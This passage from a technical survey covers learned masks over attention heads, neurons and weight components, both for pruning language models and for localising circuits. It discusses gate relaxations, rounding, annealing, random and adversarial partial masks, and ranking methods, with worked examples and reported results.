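Each head has the largest total $r_h$ with probability proportional to $e^{w_h}$. Selecting the heads with the $K$ largest totals gives a random set of $K$ heads, a procedure known as Gumbel top-K. Heads with large weights are likely to be in the set, but the noise lets training try others.

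Picking the largest total has no useful gradient, so Li and colleagues replace it with a softmax at temperature $\tau$:

$$g_h=\frac{e^{r_h/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

They then lower each head's total by adding $\log(1-g_h)$ and apply the softmax again, repeating this until they have applied it $K$ times in all. If one round picks a head completely, its total becomes minus infinity, so later rounds can't pick it again. A head's gate is the sum of its $K$ softmax results.

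Suppose three heads have totals of 2, 1 and 0, and $K$ is 2. At a temperature of 1, the gates are 1.12, 0.62 and 0.26. At 0.1, they are 1.00, 1.00 and 0.00. Both sets add up to 2, as the limit requires, but only the second resembles a choice of two heads. The first also has a gate above 1, although Li and colleagues describe the gates as lying between 0 and 1.

Training therefore starts at a high temperature and gradually lowers it, which is called annealing. Without annealing, the selection kept changing throughout training. In an annealed run that kept 12 of BERT's heads, the selection stopped changing after 14,000 steps, and the rest of the run fine-tuned the weights with those heads selected.

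Li and colleagues tested the method both after ordinary training and during it. When they applied it after training, they froze the model's weights and trained only the numbers $w_h$, which makes the method a relaxed mask like those used for localisation. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With 24 heads left, the frozen BERT stayed above 70 per cent accuracy, whereas removing heads by the gradient score of Michel and colleagues brought it below 50 per cent.

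Training weights and gates together worked better still. With 12 of the 144 heads left, accuracy dropped by 5.5 per cent. At about 80 per cent accuracy, the pruned model ran about 33 per cent faster and was about 24 per cent smaller. The reduction in size is modest because most of BERT's weights lie outside its attention heads. Methods that trained the weights with the gates beat those that kept the weights fixed at almost every number of remaining heads, so part of a pruned model's ability comes from retraining rather than from the choice of heads.

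### Learned masks in large language models

Retraining the weights of a large language model takes a lot of compute, so much recent pruning research trains only the mask. *ProxSparse* (2025) includes a frozen-weight constraint in its training, and three methods from 2026 keep the original weights fixed while they learn what to remove. Frozen weights therefore don't distinguish these pruning methods from soft masking.

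*Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each head and MLP neuron a gate $\max(0,z)$ with no upper limit. The penalty counts open gates using a separate function of $z$ that becomes steeper during training. The gates are deterministic, which removes the mismatch between gates sampled during training and the final gates. For a LLaMA model with seven billion weights, the method trains about 350,000 gates on 30 million tokens of web text in about 40 minutes.

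With 20 per cent of the heads and neurons removed, the model averaged 64.1 per cent accuracy on a set of standard tests, compared with 66.0 for the full model and 60.0 with hard concrete gates. Removing the randomness and adding a term that pushes each gate towards being either on or off accounted for 1.8 points of the improvement over hard concrete gates, and allowing gates above 1 accounted for another 2.2.

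The final gates centre on 1, with some well above it. A large gate doesn't necessarily mean that its component is important, because it may be making up for a component that was removed. If three components each contribute 1 to a total of 3 and the budget allows only two of them, gates of 1.5 on those two restore the total. After training, Huang and colleagues multiply the gates into the weights, so this compensation becomes part of the smaller model.

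*GRASPrune* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a hard mask at every training step. It ranks all units by a trained score, keeps units from the top until it reaches its budget, and runs the model with only those. It computes gradients as if the mask were soft. The budget counts weights, so one head of LLaMA-2-7B uses as much of it as about 171 MLP neurons. There is normally no reason for a localisation penalty to depend on a unit's size.

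GRASPrune removed half of the model's parameters in about six minutes, including the time for a last stage that trains scaling factors for the remaining units. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 5.5 to 12.2, a factor of 2.2, but the gates and scaling factors had been trained on other text from WikiText-2. On two other collections, perplexity rose by factors of 3.8 and 4.6. With 20 per cent of the parameters removed, a competing method called FLAP did worse than GRASPrune on WikiText-2 but better on the other two collections, which suggests that GRASPrune's choice of units to keep partly reflects its training text.

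*LEAP* (Mozaffari, Hourri and colleagues, 2026) also uses gates, but trains one for each individual weight, in models with up to eight billion weights. An earlier method, MaskLLM, learns which two weights to keep in every group of four, a pattern that graphics chips can use to speed up computation. *MaskPro* (2025) notes that training MaskLLM can take more compute than fine-tuning the whole model. MaskLLM needed 1,280 GPU-hours for a model with seven billion weights, and LEAP needed 276 for one with eight billion, though on newer and faster chips.

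LEAP's objective contains a term that rewards keeping large weights. Removing it lowered average accuracy from 44.9 to 42.9 per cent on a model with half a billion weights. The term helps compression, but it also means that a weight can be kept partly because it is large. In another test, starting training from random gates instead of a quick heuristic mask left accuracy unchanged but raised perplexity from 11.9 to 14.4. Equal accuracy is therefore poor evidence that two masks are equally good, and even weaker evidence that they select the same parts.

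### What each kind of mask is for

The gates are nearly the same, but almost everything around them differs.

| | Pruning | Soft masking for localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A smaller or faster model | A map of the components behind a behaviour |
| Weights | Often retrained with the gates or after them, frozen in some recent work | Frozen |
| Resting value | "Removed", or a budget for the whole model instead | "Untouched" or "removed", depending on the question |
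| Exact zeros | Needed, because a nearly closed gate saves nothing | Helpful for reading the map, but not essential |
| Data | General text, or all the examples of a broad task | Examples that isolate one behaviour |
| Success | Accuracy, perplexity, speed and memory use | A change in the behaviour, or its preservation, with little effect on anything else |

The difference in goals is clearest when two components do the same job. Pruning should delete one of them to make the model smaller, and it doesn't matter which, but the remaining component is then only one of the two places where the original model computes the behaviour.

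The choice of data matters almost as much. Suppose a head lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in a thousand and does nothing elsewhere. On general text it lowers the average loss by 0.002 nats, and any ordinary penalty will remove it. On a dataset of only those rare tokens, it lowers the average loss by 2 nats and will stay. Huang and colleagues found a milder effect when they trained masks on instructions and answers instead of web text. Average accuracy was 0.5 and 0.9 points lower on the two models they tested. They suggest that such data may favour behaviours that don't carry over to their tests.

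A drop in performance that is acceptable for compression can include the loss of a whole behaviour. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) looks for masks over BERT's heads and MLPs that retain at least 90 per cent of the full model's performance on a task. A model could meet that standard while failing every example of a construction that makes up a tenth of the test. In activation scaling, Stoehr and colleagues instead judge a mask by whether it flips one particular answer and leaves other predictions unchanged.

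With a fixed penalty, an open gate means that its component is worth more than $\lambda$, whereas with a fixed budget it means that the component ranks high enough among the others. If a model has 50 useful heads and the budget allows 30, training removes 20 useful ones. If only 10 heads are useful, the budget leaves room for 20 that do nothing, unless the method can leave part of the budget unused.

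### Why a retrained network no longer describes the original

Suppose one head supplies 0.2 of a behaviour and a second supplies 0.8, and the loss is the missing fraction of the behaviour plus 0.1 for each open gate. In the frozen network, the loss is 0.2 with both heads kept, 0.3 with only the second, and 0.9 with only the first. The best mask therefore keeps both heads, which fairly reflects how the network produces the behaviour.

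If the weights are trained too, either head can learn to produce the whole behaviour alone, so the best solution keeps only one head and has a total loss of 0.1. If the first head is the one kept, the pruned network depends on it completely, even though it contributed only a fifth of the behaviour before. An experimenter who studied the pruned network would describe that network accurately but be misled about the original.

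Something like this happened in the translation model. As Voita and colleagues removed more encoder heads, some functions "drifted" to the remaining ones, and positional heads began to track grammatical relations. Freezing the decoder kept the functions inside the encoder, but they could still move between heads. A head that tracks subjects and verbs after pruning may therefore have attended only to the next word before pruning.

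*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) points out that if the other heads change too much during fine-tuning, the pruned network's heads no longer correspond one-to-one to the original heads, and their roles and importance may not carry over. How much change is too much remains an open question. A simple check would be to apply the learned mask to the original weights and measure the behaviour again. If the behaviour collapses, the mask describes the retrained network rather than the original.

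Freezing the weights avoids this problem, but the scaling factors in GRASPrune and the gates above 1 in Huang and colleagues' method still let the remaining parts compensate for the removed ones.

### Survival as evidence of importance

The results of Voita and colleagues are the best support for the argument that a model needs the heads that survive pruning. They identified the heads' roles before pruning, and a separate method that traces the output back through the network had already ranked many of the specialised heads as important. Pruning then tended to remove heads without a recognisable role first.

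Their evidence shows that a translation model keeps some way to find neighbouring words and grammatical relations as its heads are pruned. It doesn't show that the remaining heads were indispensable at the start, because functions can move between heads during pruning.

Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, removed heads at random to test whether the choice of heads matters, then fine-tuned what was left. A translation model lost at most 0.15 BLEU with 60 per cent of its 144 heads gone, and less than 1 BLEU with 75 per cent gone. They also compared keeping more heads in the layers that Voita and colleagues had found important with removing more heads from those layers. At 50 per cent pruning, keeping more gave 29.01 BLEU and removing more gave 29.35. At 75 per cent, the scores were 28.48 and 28.35, so neither choice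 was consistently better.

Budhraja and colleagues conclude that interpreting heads "does not strongly inform pruning", but their experiment tests less than that phrase may suggest. They chose how many heads to keep in each layer and then picked the heads at random, so they tested how much it matters which layers the heads are in. They did not compare heads that had readable roles with heads that had none.

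Together, the two studies can partly fill this gap, because both pruned English-to-Russian models with 144 heads and report results for the same total numbers of surviving heads. The table gives the change in BLEU from each study's full model. The middle column gives results for models that Voita and colleagues trained from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as their pruned models. The ranges in the last column cover three ways of dividing the surviving heads among the types of attention.

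| Heads left | Learned gates (Voita and colleagues) | Same layout from scratch (Voita and colleagues) | Random heads (Budhraja and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | +0.02 | −0.13 | −0.13 to +0.04 |
| 58 | −0.24 | −0.65 | −0.61 to −0.31 |
| 36 | −0.54 | −1.04 | −1.14 to −1.05 |
| 26 | −0.70 | −1.19 | −2.14 to −1.26 |

With about half of the heads left, random selection did as well as learned selection, to within the roughly 0.2 BLEU by which repeated random prunings differed, so we can infer very little about a head from its survival at that level. With 26 heads left, learned selection lost roughly a third to a bit over half as much BLEU as random selection, so the choice of heads had begun to matter. The comparison is rough because the studies trained their models differently and the learned gates also chose how to spread the heads over the layers.

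Results for BERT are similar. On the sentence task that Li and colleagues used, removing 90 per cent of the heads at random lowered accuracy from 83.7 to 75.1 per cent, even after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues' pruning left slightly fewer heads and lowered accuracy by only 5.5 per cent, though on a different half of the validation data. The location of the heads again made some difference. In 14 of 16 comparisons, Budhraja and colleagues found that removing all the attention heads from the middle layers did more damage than removing them from the same number of layers at the top and bottom.

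They also thought the important heads might be those that did most of the compensating during BERT's fine-tuning, but they found no such heads. The average change in attention weights differed by less than 10 per cent between any two layers, so the recovery was spread almost evenly over the remaining heads.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* distinguishes two meanings of importance, which explain some of the disagreement. In the first, the other heads stay fixed, and a head is important if the existing network fails without it. In the second, the other heads can adapt, and a head is important if even a retrained network can't replace it. The head that supplied 0.8 of the behaviour in the example above is important only in the first sense. Localisation usually concerns the network as it is, so a head that retraining could replace may still be the one the experimenter is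 looking for.

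## Hard masks used for interpretation

Freezing the weights ensures that a mask describes the original network, but the gates can still end up anywhere between 0 and 1. Researchers looking for a circuit usually want each component to be either in or out, so they train a relaxed mask on a frozen model and try to finish with a hard one. The techniques come from pruning, but here they don't make the model smaller or faster.

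### From input words to connections

DiffMask, an early method of this kind, uses hard concrete gates to mask input words and leaves the network intact. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues introduced it in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020). A small model is trained to predict from BERT's hidden layers which words BERT doesn't need. They argued that searching for the smallest sufficient set of words separately for each input removes too much, because some words can be recognised as unnecessary only in hindsight. Predicting from a given layer shows what information is already available at that layer.

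Two studies from 2021 masked individual weights. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush) introduced subnetwork probing, which searches a model, in this case BERT, for a subnetwork that performs a linguistic task. The usual alternative is to train a small classifier on the model's activations, but the classifier may learn the task itself. The subnetworks were more accurate than these classifiers on trained models and less accurate on random ones, so they gave a better indication of what the model had learned. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber) trained a separate weight mask for each function a network performs, and found that common networks mostly fail to reuse weights when they need the same function more than once.

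De Cao, Schmid and colleagues moved from weights to neurons in a 2021 preprint, *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*. They searched LSTMs, an older kind of language model, for the neurons that encode gender bias or whether a verb's subject is singular or plural. In each case, intervening on a small set of neurons was enough to change the model's predictions.

*Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (Davies, Nadeau and colleagues, 2023) defines the behaviour through several conditions. For example, the answer to the prompt "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =" is 7. Replacing the right components' activations with those from a prompt where x = 4 should change the answer to 6. Using activations from a prompt with a minus sign should leave it at 7, because the components should carry the variable's value and not the operation. In LLaMA-13B, a mask trained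 on such conditions selected nine of 1,600 attention heads and one MLP.

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) masks the connections between components. On GPT-2, the resulting circuits needed fewer than half as many connections as equally faithful circuits from earlier methods. On CodeLlama-13B, circuits with less than 0.04 per cent of the connections matched the full model on the task tested.

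### What rounding can destroy

The final step in most of these methods is to round the gates, and this can change what the masked network does. Suppose ten heads each supply one unit of a signal and the behaviour needs three:

$$\min(m_1+\dots+m_{10},\;3).$$

The behaviour is intact with all ten gates at 0.3. As in the earlier example with two interchangeable heads, this mask has the same L1 penalty as a hard mask, in this case one with three gates open. Rounding at a threshold of 0.5 closes all ten gates and removes the behaviour. A threshold of 0.2 keeps all ten heads, seven more than the task needs. Keeping the three highest gates would work, but only because these heads are interchangeable.

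A head can matter even when its gate is close to 0. Suppose a head writes +4 or −4 in the first coordinate of the residual stream, depending on which of two names is right, while the other components together write 3 in the second. The stream is $(\pm4,\,3)$, and after normalisation the next layer receives $(\pm0.8,\,0.6)$. If a mask sets the other components' gates to 0 and the head's gate to 0.1, with zero as the reference value, the stream becomes $(\pm0.4,\,0)$, which normalises to $(\pm1,\,0)$. The penalty on the head's gate is a tenth of its full value, but the head's signal reaches the next layer more strongly than in the full model, and rounding the gate to 0 would remove it.

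Yan and colleagues measured how far a mask is from hard by summing $m(1-m)$ over all gates. A gate contributes 0.25 when its value $m$ is 0.5 and nothing when it is 0 or 1. When they trained masks over attention heads with the method of Davies and colleagues, this sum did not approach zero, so rounding the gates at the end still changed the mask substantially. They attribute the method's poor results in their experiments to this. The plotted comparison uses a single penalty strength for that method, so it may not show the method at its best.

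### Annealing, and circuits combined as sets

One remedy is to harden the gates gradually while training can still respond. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, set each gate to

$$m=\sigma(\beta s)$$

and raise $\beta$ after every pass through the data, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature in the baseline mask of Arora and colleagues. After training, every gate with a positive $s$ becomes 1 and the rest become 0. If $\beta$ has grown large enough, this last step changes very little.

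In the example with ten heads, a gate of 0.3 corresponds to $s=-0.85$ at $\beta=1$. Doubling $\beta$ lowers each gate to 0.155 and removes almost half of the behaviour. Training then has to raise some gates to recover it, and because $\beta$ magnifies any difference between them, it tends to raise those that are already slightly higher. However, early decisions become hard to reverse, because gates near 0 or 1 receive almost no gradient.

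Mondorf and colleagues trained an encoder-decoder transformer with about 58 million weights to edit strings of symbols in ten ways, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. They then froze it and used mean ablation to train one mask per operation over the individual neurons in the outputs of its attention and feed-forward modules. The loss compared the masked model's predictions with the full model's. As a check, they ran the method on four small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, where the correct neurons are known, and it recovered all of them.

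Each circuit contained between 13 and 39 per cent of the neurons. Circuits for related operations shared more neurons. The circuits for reversing and swapping each contained about 16 per cent of the neurons, and the neurons they shared made up 42 per cent of their union. For two random sets of that size, the figure would be about 9 per cent.

Because the masks are hard, Mondorf and colleagues could also combine two circuits by taking every neuron that belongs to either one. They combined the circuit for "repeat", which writes a string twice, with the circuit for "reverse". Neither circuit alone can do "echo", which copies a string and adds its last symbol again, but the combined circuit gets 78 per cent of echo examples right.

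| Neurons kept | Echo | Copy | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat circuit | 6% | 90% | 86% | 12% |
| Reverse circuit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Both | 78% | 80% | 69% | 10% |

One possible explanation is that one circuit copies the string and the other supplies its last symbol, which is where a reversed string begins. Another is that the larger set leaves more of the full model in place, and the full model is almost perfect at echo. Size alone can't explain the last column, though, where accuracy on reversing falls from 96 to 10 per cent even though the union contains every neuron of the reverse circuit. The union adds neurons from the repeat circuit and also uses that circuit's average values for everything outside it, so either change could be responsible. In both cases, the reverse circuit's behaviour depends on what surrounds it, including the constants that replace the removed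 neurons. Mondorf and colleagues likewise found that zero ablation led to notably different circuits from mean ablation.

### Penalising values in the middle

Yan and colleagues add a term to the objective that charges for intermediate values directly. They look for components whose replacement with counterfactual values has the largest joint effect on a metric such as gender bias. Let $q=1-m$ be the share of a component's output that the counterfactual value replaces, so that $q=0$ leaves the component untouched. The penalty is

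$$\lambda_1\sum_i q_i+\lambda_2\sum_i q_i(1-q_i).$$

The first sum is the usual L1 penalty. The second is largest when every $q$ is 0.5 and vanishes when each is 0 or 1. Differentiating the penalty gives

$$\lambda_1+\lambda_2(1-2q_i),$$

so the penalty pushes $q$ down below $\tfrac12(1+\lambda_1/\lambda_2)$ and up above it. With $\lambda_1=0.0001$ and $\lambda_2=0.001$, values used in one of the experiments, the tipping point is 0.55. The gradient printed in the paper has a minus sign in place of the plus before $\lambda_1/\lambda_2$. That would put the tipping point at 0.45 and, implausibly, make it easier to select a component as the sparsity penalty grew. If the two weights are equal, as in another experiment, the tipping point is 1, and only the task loss can keep a component selected.

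All the values start at 0.5, so a strong early penalty would settle them before the task loss had much influence. Yan and colleagues therefore raise both weights gradually. After each pass through the data, they select every component with $q$ above 0.5, and they stop once the selection is no larger than the target size. In an ablation study, removing the first sum kept the mask from ever becoming sparse, and removing the second weakened the mask's effect on the metric.

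The metric also needs adjusting because it is a relative change $\ell$ in a ratio of probabilities, which has no upper limit and can produce very large gradients. Training instead minimises $1/(1+\ell)$, which lies between 0 and 1 when $\ell$ is positive. This makes the penalty weights easier to choose, but it also shrinks the differences between large effects. Raising $\ell$ from 100 to 1,000 lowers the loss by only 0.009, so a modest penalty can outweigh a tenfold increase in $\ell$.

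The table compares the method with two simpler searches over the 384 attention heads of GPT-2 medium, using WinoGender, a set of sentences about occupations and pronouns. Top-k search tests each component alone and keeps the best ones. Greedy search adds one component at a time, testing every remaining candidate at each step. "Random" is the best of 1,000 random sets.

| Method | Effect with 10% of heads | Effect with 40% of heads | Minutes |
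|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.138 | 0.173 | 7.23 |
| Top-k | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.76 |
| Greedy | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357.28 |
| Trained mask | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.56 |

The trained mask was 1.76 times as fast as top-k search and 229 times as fast as greedy search, and it had nearly the same effect as greedy search. Greedy search is slow because choosing 40 per cent of 384 heads takes about 47,000 evaluations, compared with 384 for top-k search. The trained mask's speed advantage over top-k search depends on model size. On GPT-2 small, top-k search was faster (0.50 minutes against 0.79), while on GPT-2 XL the trained mask was more than eight times as fast. Yan and colleagues also tried a grid of penalty weights, and each additional setting requires another training run.

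Methods can select different heads and still have nearly equal effects. On GPT-2 small with 20 per cent of the heads selected, the reported overlap implies that the trained mask shared about 22 of its 28 heads with greedy search and about 17 with top-k search. The trained mask did not always outperform top-k search. On Llama-3.2-1B with 10 per cent of the heads selected, its effect on WinoGender was 0.366, compared with 0.450 for top-k search.

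The effects were far larger for MLP neurons. Swapping 5 per cent of GPT-2 medium's neurons multiplied the ratio of probabilities by 68 million when the trained mask selected them, and by about 100 when top-k search did. No ordinary sentence mixes activations from two prompts in this way, so an effect this large is probably better evidence of how far an intervention can shift the model's output than of how the model normally handles gender. The size of the neuron effects also made it difficult to search for heads and neurons together, because the mask filled its limited places almost entirely with neurons. Treating each layer's neurons as one component solved this. On the arithmetic task of Davies and colleagues, the method then selected eight heads and two MLPs in LLaMA-13B, again ten components in total.

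### Running the hard mask during training

A straight-through estimator, the technique behind GRASPrune and the fact-localisation masks of Elhelo and colleagues, avoids the final rounding step altogether by running a hard mask during training and treating it as soft only when calculating gradients. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, use a version that always selects exactly $k$ attention heads:

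$$\tilde m=\text{hard}(s)+s-\text{stopgrad}(s)$$

Here $s$ is a head's soft score between 0 and 1, and $\text{hard}(s)$ is 1 if the score is among the $k$ highest and 0 otherwise. $\text{stopgrad}$ returns its input unchanged but is treated as a constant when computing gradients. In the forward pass, the last two terms cancel and leave the hard mask. In the backward pass, the gradient flows only through the middle term.

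Suppose $k=1$ and two heads have scores of 0.50 and 0.48, so the network runs with only the first selected. If the gradient indicates that selecting the second would lower the loss more, training raises its score relative to the first. Once the second head's score is higher, the network runs with that head instead. The gradient's estimate can be wrong because the gradient at a gate value of 0 measures the effect of opening the gate slightly, while selection opens it completely. If a head has an effect only once its gate passes 0.5, its gradient at 0 is zero, so training does not raise its score.

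Zou and colleagues used this mask to study how a model reports a change to its own activations. The prompt lists ten labelled words. In some runs, they leave the text unchanged but add a vector representing a concept to the residual stream at one of the words, which they call injection. The model must give the label of the affected word, or "none" if there was no injection. They trained one mask to find heads whose outputs, when copied from an injected run into a clean run, make the model name a position. They trained another to find heads whose outputs, when copied from a clean run into an injected run, make it answer "none". Both masks act only at the last token of the prompt.

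Zou and colleagues tried masks of 1 to 64 heads and chose 32, the smallest number at which the trained masks beat random sets of heads from the same layers in both directions on all three models. This is 2.8 to 4.2 per cent of each model's heads, but because they searched only a few middle layers, it is a quarter of the candidates in Llama and Gemma and a seventh in Qwen. The effect therefore seems to be spread over many heads, and 32 is more a convenient cut-off than a natural boundary.

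The results on new concepts and new words are averages over six ways of labelling the positions. Zou and colleagues trained the masks on only one of the six.

| Model | "None" in injected runs | The same, with clean outputs in 32 heads | Position named in clean runs | The same, with injected outputs in 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7% | 81.5% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% | 60.7% | 37.2% | 69.3% |
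| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 80.7% | 12.2% | 62.6% |

Suppressing reports worked better than producing them. The clean outputs closed 85 to 94 per cent of the gap between injected and clean runs, and the injected outputs closed 60 to 86 per cent. The two masks shared 16 to 18 of their 32 heads, compared with about five expected by chance in Qwen and eight in the other two models. So the heads that can switch reporting off partly differ from those that can switch it on, although the two masks were also trained under somewhat different conditions.

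The same study shows that a joint search can find effects that testing heads one at a time misses. Zou and colleagues also replaced the output of each head separately and measured how often the model still gave the right position. Only one or two heads per model stood out, all in a single later layer, and these influenced which position the model gave. The test counted "none" as an error, so it would also have revealed any head that could suppress reports by itself. Most heads had almost no effect alone, but replacing 32 of them together suppressed most reports.

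### Random and adversarial partial masks

The remaining approach makes intermediate values unreliable, so that the network can't depend on them. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A small trained function then predicts each part's "causal importance" $g$ on a given input, a number between 0 and 1. At every training step, the part's gate takes a random value between $g$ and 1:

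$$m=g+(1-g)\,u,\qquad u\ \text{uniform between 0 and 1}$$

The masked network must reproduce the original network's output, and a penalty pushes every $g$ towards 0. If a part has $g=0$, the network must work with that part at any strength, from fully removed to fully present. If $g=0.95$, weakening the part by up to 5 per cent should be safe. The value of $g$ is therefore the lowest setting at which the network should still work, a definite meaning that an ordinary gate value lacks.

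This fixes the problem with the head that transmitted a name at a gate of 0.1. That mask worked only because the other components were closed. If those components have an importance of 0, their gates now vary between 0 and 1. When they happen to be fully open while the head's gate is at 0.1, the next layer receives $\pm0.13$ in the first coordinate instead of $\pm0.8$. This makes the output worse, so training has to raise the head's importance.

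However, random gates don't solve the problem of the ten heads. Suppose all ten have an importance of 0, so each gate is uniform between 0 and 1. Their sum averages 5 and falls below the required 3 in only 1.3 per cent of draws. The training loss would therefore barely reflect the fact that removing all ten destroys the behaviour, and the learned scores could imply that none of them matters.

The successor method, described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), searches for such failures deliberately. It adds masks and uses gradient ascent to make them do as much damage as possible within the permitted range. For the ten heads, it would soon find the setting with every gate closed. The method split a four-layer language model with 67 million weights into about 10,000 active parts.

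They then trained masks to find the parts of the model behind a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A mask trained without random or adversarial gates kept six parts and raised the probability to 0.895. When they attacked this mask by using four steps of gradient ascent to choose the gates of the supposedly unimportant parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. A mask trained with random gates kept 14 parts, and the probability collapsed in the same way under attack. A mask trained with both random and adversarial gates kept 150 parts, and the probability under attack was 0.443.

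| Training of the mask | Parts kept | Probability of "her" under adversarial gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gates only | 6 | Below 0.0005 |
| Random gates | 14 | Below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial gates | 150 | 0.443 |

The six parts are still informative because they correspond almost exactly to the two strongest routes in the larger set, one carrying the gender of "princess" and the other responding to the verb. They also predict "her" after "The lady lost". The six parts are enough to produce the word when all other parts are removed, but none of them suppresses the alternatives when other parts are partly active. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same weakness probably affects much of the earlier research that uses masks to find circuits.

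How much this matters depends on the adversary. Partial ablations chosen to cause damage are even further from normal operation than ordinary ablations, and any network may fail if the attack is strong enough. The full decomposition also fails, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.83 after 20 steps of attack and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. The figure of 150 parts therefore depends on how strong the attack was during training, just as the size of an ordinary mask depends on $\lambda$.

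Training with partial masks seems to make rounding less harmful. Using the importance values directly as gates gave the 67-million-weight model a loss of 2.99 nats per token, compared with 2.71 for the original. Opening every gate with an importance above 0 and closing the rest gave 2.94, and raising the threshold to 0.5 gave 3.02. The choice between these methods made little difference, but none came close to the original's loss. The best of the three predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training.

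### When exact zeros are worth the trouble

A claim that a set of components performs a task by itself requires every other gate to be exactly zero. If the other gates are at 0.1, the excluded components may still transmit information the task requires, as the example with the two names showed. Researchers also need to know exactly which components belong to a circuit when they compare circuits by their overlap, combine them as Mondorf and colleagues did, or check them against a compiled program. Tracing a computation by hand requires a short list of components.

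A graded map is more informative when the behaviour is spread over many components. In the example with ten heads, a hard mask selects three and does not show that the other seven could serve the same function, whereas ten gates at 0.3 at least show that all ten contribute. Graded values also suit questions about strength or direction, as in activation scaling.

Measuring the behaviour before and after rounding helps to decide between the soft mask and the hard one. If the two results agree, the hard mask loses nothing important and is easier to use. If the behaviour collapses after rounding, it depended partly on the intermediate values, and a list of the components that the hard mask keeps describes a different masked network from the one that training produced.

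## Ranking components instead of selecting them

A trained mask describes a circuit of one size. A mask that keeps 32 heads doesn't show which ten to keep in a smaller circuit, or which head to add as the 33rd. Researchers who want to see how a behaviour builds up as they restore components have to train a new mask for each size.

Those masks may not fit inside one another. Suppose the strength of a behaviour is

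$$\max\big(0.6\,m_A,\;0.5\,(m_B+m_C)\big).$$

The best single component is A, but the best pair is B and C, so no ranking of the three gives the best circuit at both sizes. Adding A first gives strengths of 0.6, 0.6 and 1 as the circuit grows from one component to three, while adding B and C first gives 0.5, 1 and 1.

Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues introduced in September 2026, trains a single ranking of components that should work reasonably well at every mask size. Using one ranking instead of a separate mask for each size may make little difference in practice. When they trained two older kinds of mask at six to nine sizes each, a larger mask contained on average 97 per cent of a smaller one's components with one method and 90 per cent with the other. Some of that overlap is due to chance, because a mask that keeps most of the network will contain most of any smaller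 mask.

### A random budget at every step

Each component has a score $s_i$, which starts at 0. A training step begins by drawing a budget $k$ at random, anywhere from 1 to one less than the number of components, along with a prompt and its counterfactual. It then turns the scores into gates that add up to the budget:

$$m_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k),\qquad \sum_i m_i=k$$

This is the sigmoid top-k mask. All components share the shift $c_k$, which is found by bisection. The model runs with these gates, using the counterfactual activations as reference values, and gradient descent adjusts the scores to favour the original prompt's answer.

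Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, the shift is about −1.1 and the gates are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, the shift is about +1.1 and the gates are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. A larger budget raises every gate's value but never changes their order, so the masks nest like the Russian dolls the method is named after.

The budget replaces the sparsity penalty, so there is no $\lambda$ to choose. The gates are still soft, so the budget of 1 in the example can be split across several gates. Training can push the gates closer to 0 or 1 by spreading the scores out. For example, scores of 20, 0 and −20 would give almost exactly (1, 0, 0).

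Arora and colleagues also tried running the model with a hard mask and using the soft mask only for gradients, as GRASPrune does. This made little difference on average, but when they combined it with a preference for small budgets, the ranking for one model on the indirect-object task was no better than random.

### From one gradient to a trained ranking

Let $a_i$ be the gate gradient derived earlier, $g\cdot(h-r)$, for component $i$ in the masked model. The gradient for its score is

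$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial s_i}=m_i(1-m_i)\,(a_i-\bar a),$$

where $\bar a$ is the average of all the gate gradients, weighted by $m(1-m)$. In other words, each step computes an ordinary activation-times-gradient score, but in the current masked model and relative to the other components.

Suppose the gates are again 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and their gradients are −0.1, −0.6 and −0.2, so opening any gate would lower the loss. The average gradient, weighted by the gates, is −0.23. Only the second component's gradient is below this average, so its score rises and the other two fall. This competition serves the same purpose as a sparsity penalty, because the gates have a fixed sum and one can open only if others close.

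The factor $m(1-m)$ concentrates the updates on components near the cut-off. For the third component, this factor is only 0.04 with a budget of 1, but 0.21 with a budget of 2. Random budgets keep moving the cut-off, which helps train gates near 0 or 1 that would otherwise hardly respond.

At the first step all the scores are equal, so every gate has the same value $t$, the budget divided by the number of components. Averaged over the possible budgets, the first gradient is approximately

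$$\int_0^1 t(1-t)\,\big(a_i(t)-\bar a(t)\big)\,dt.$$

Integrated gradients (2017) averages $a_i(t)$ along a path from the counterfactual to the original, giving every point equal weight. The first step of Matryoshka attribution subtracts $\bar a$ and gives more weight to the middle of the path, but is otherwise the same. Drawing mostly small budgets shifts that weight towards the counterfactual end, where little of the original computation is present. Standard versions of integrated gradients for language models also take a slightly different path, because they blend the two prompts' input embeddings rather than every component's output.

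Averaging along a path solves a problem that the gradient of the full model has with redundancy. Suppose A and B are interchangeable and C makes a smaller contribution of its own:

$$\min(m_A+m_B,\;1)+0.4\,m_C$$

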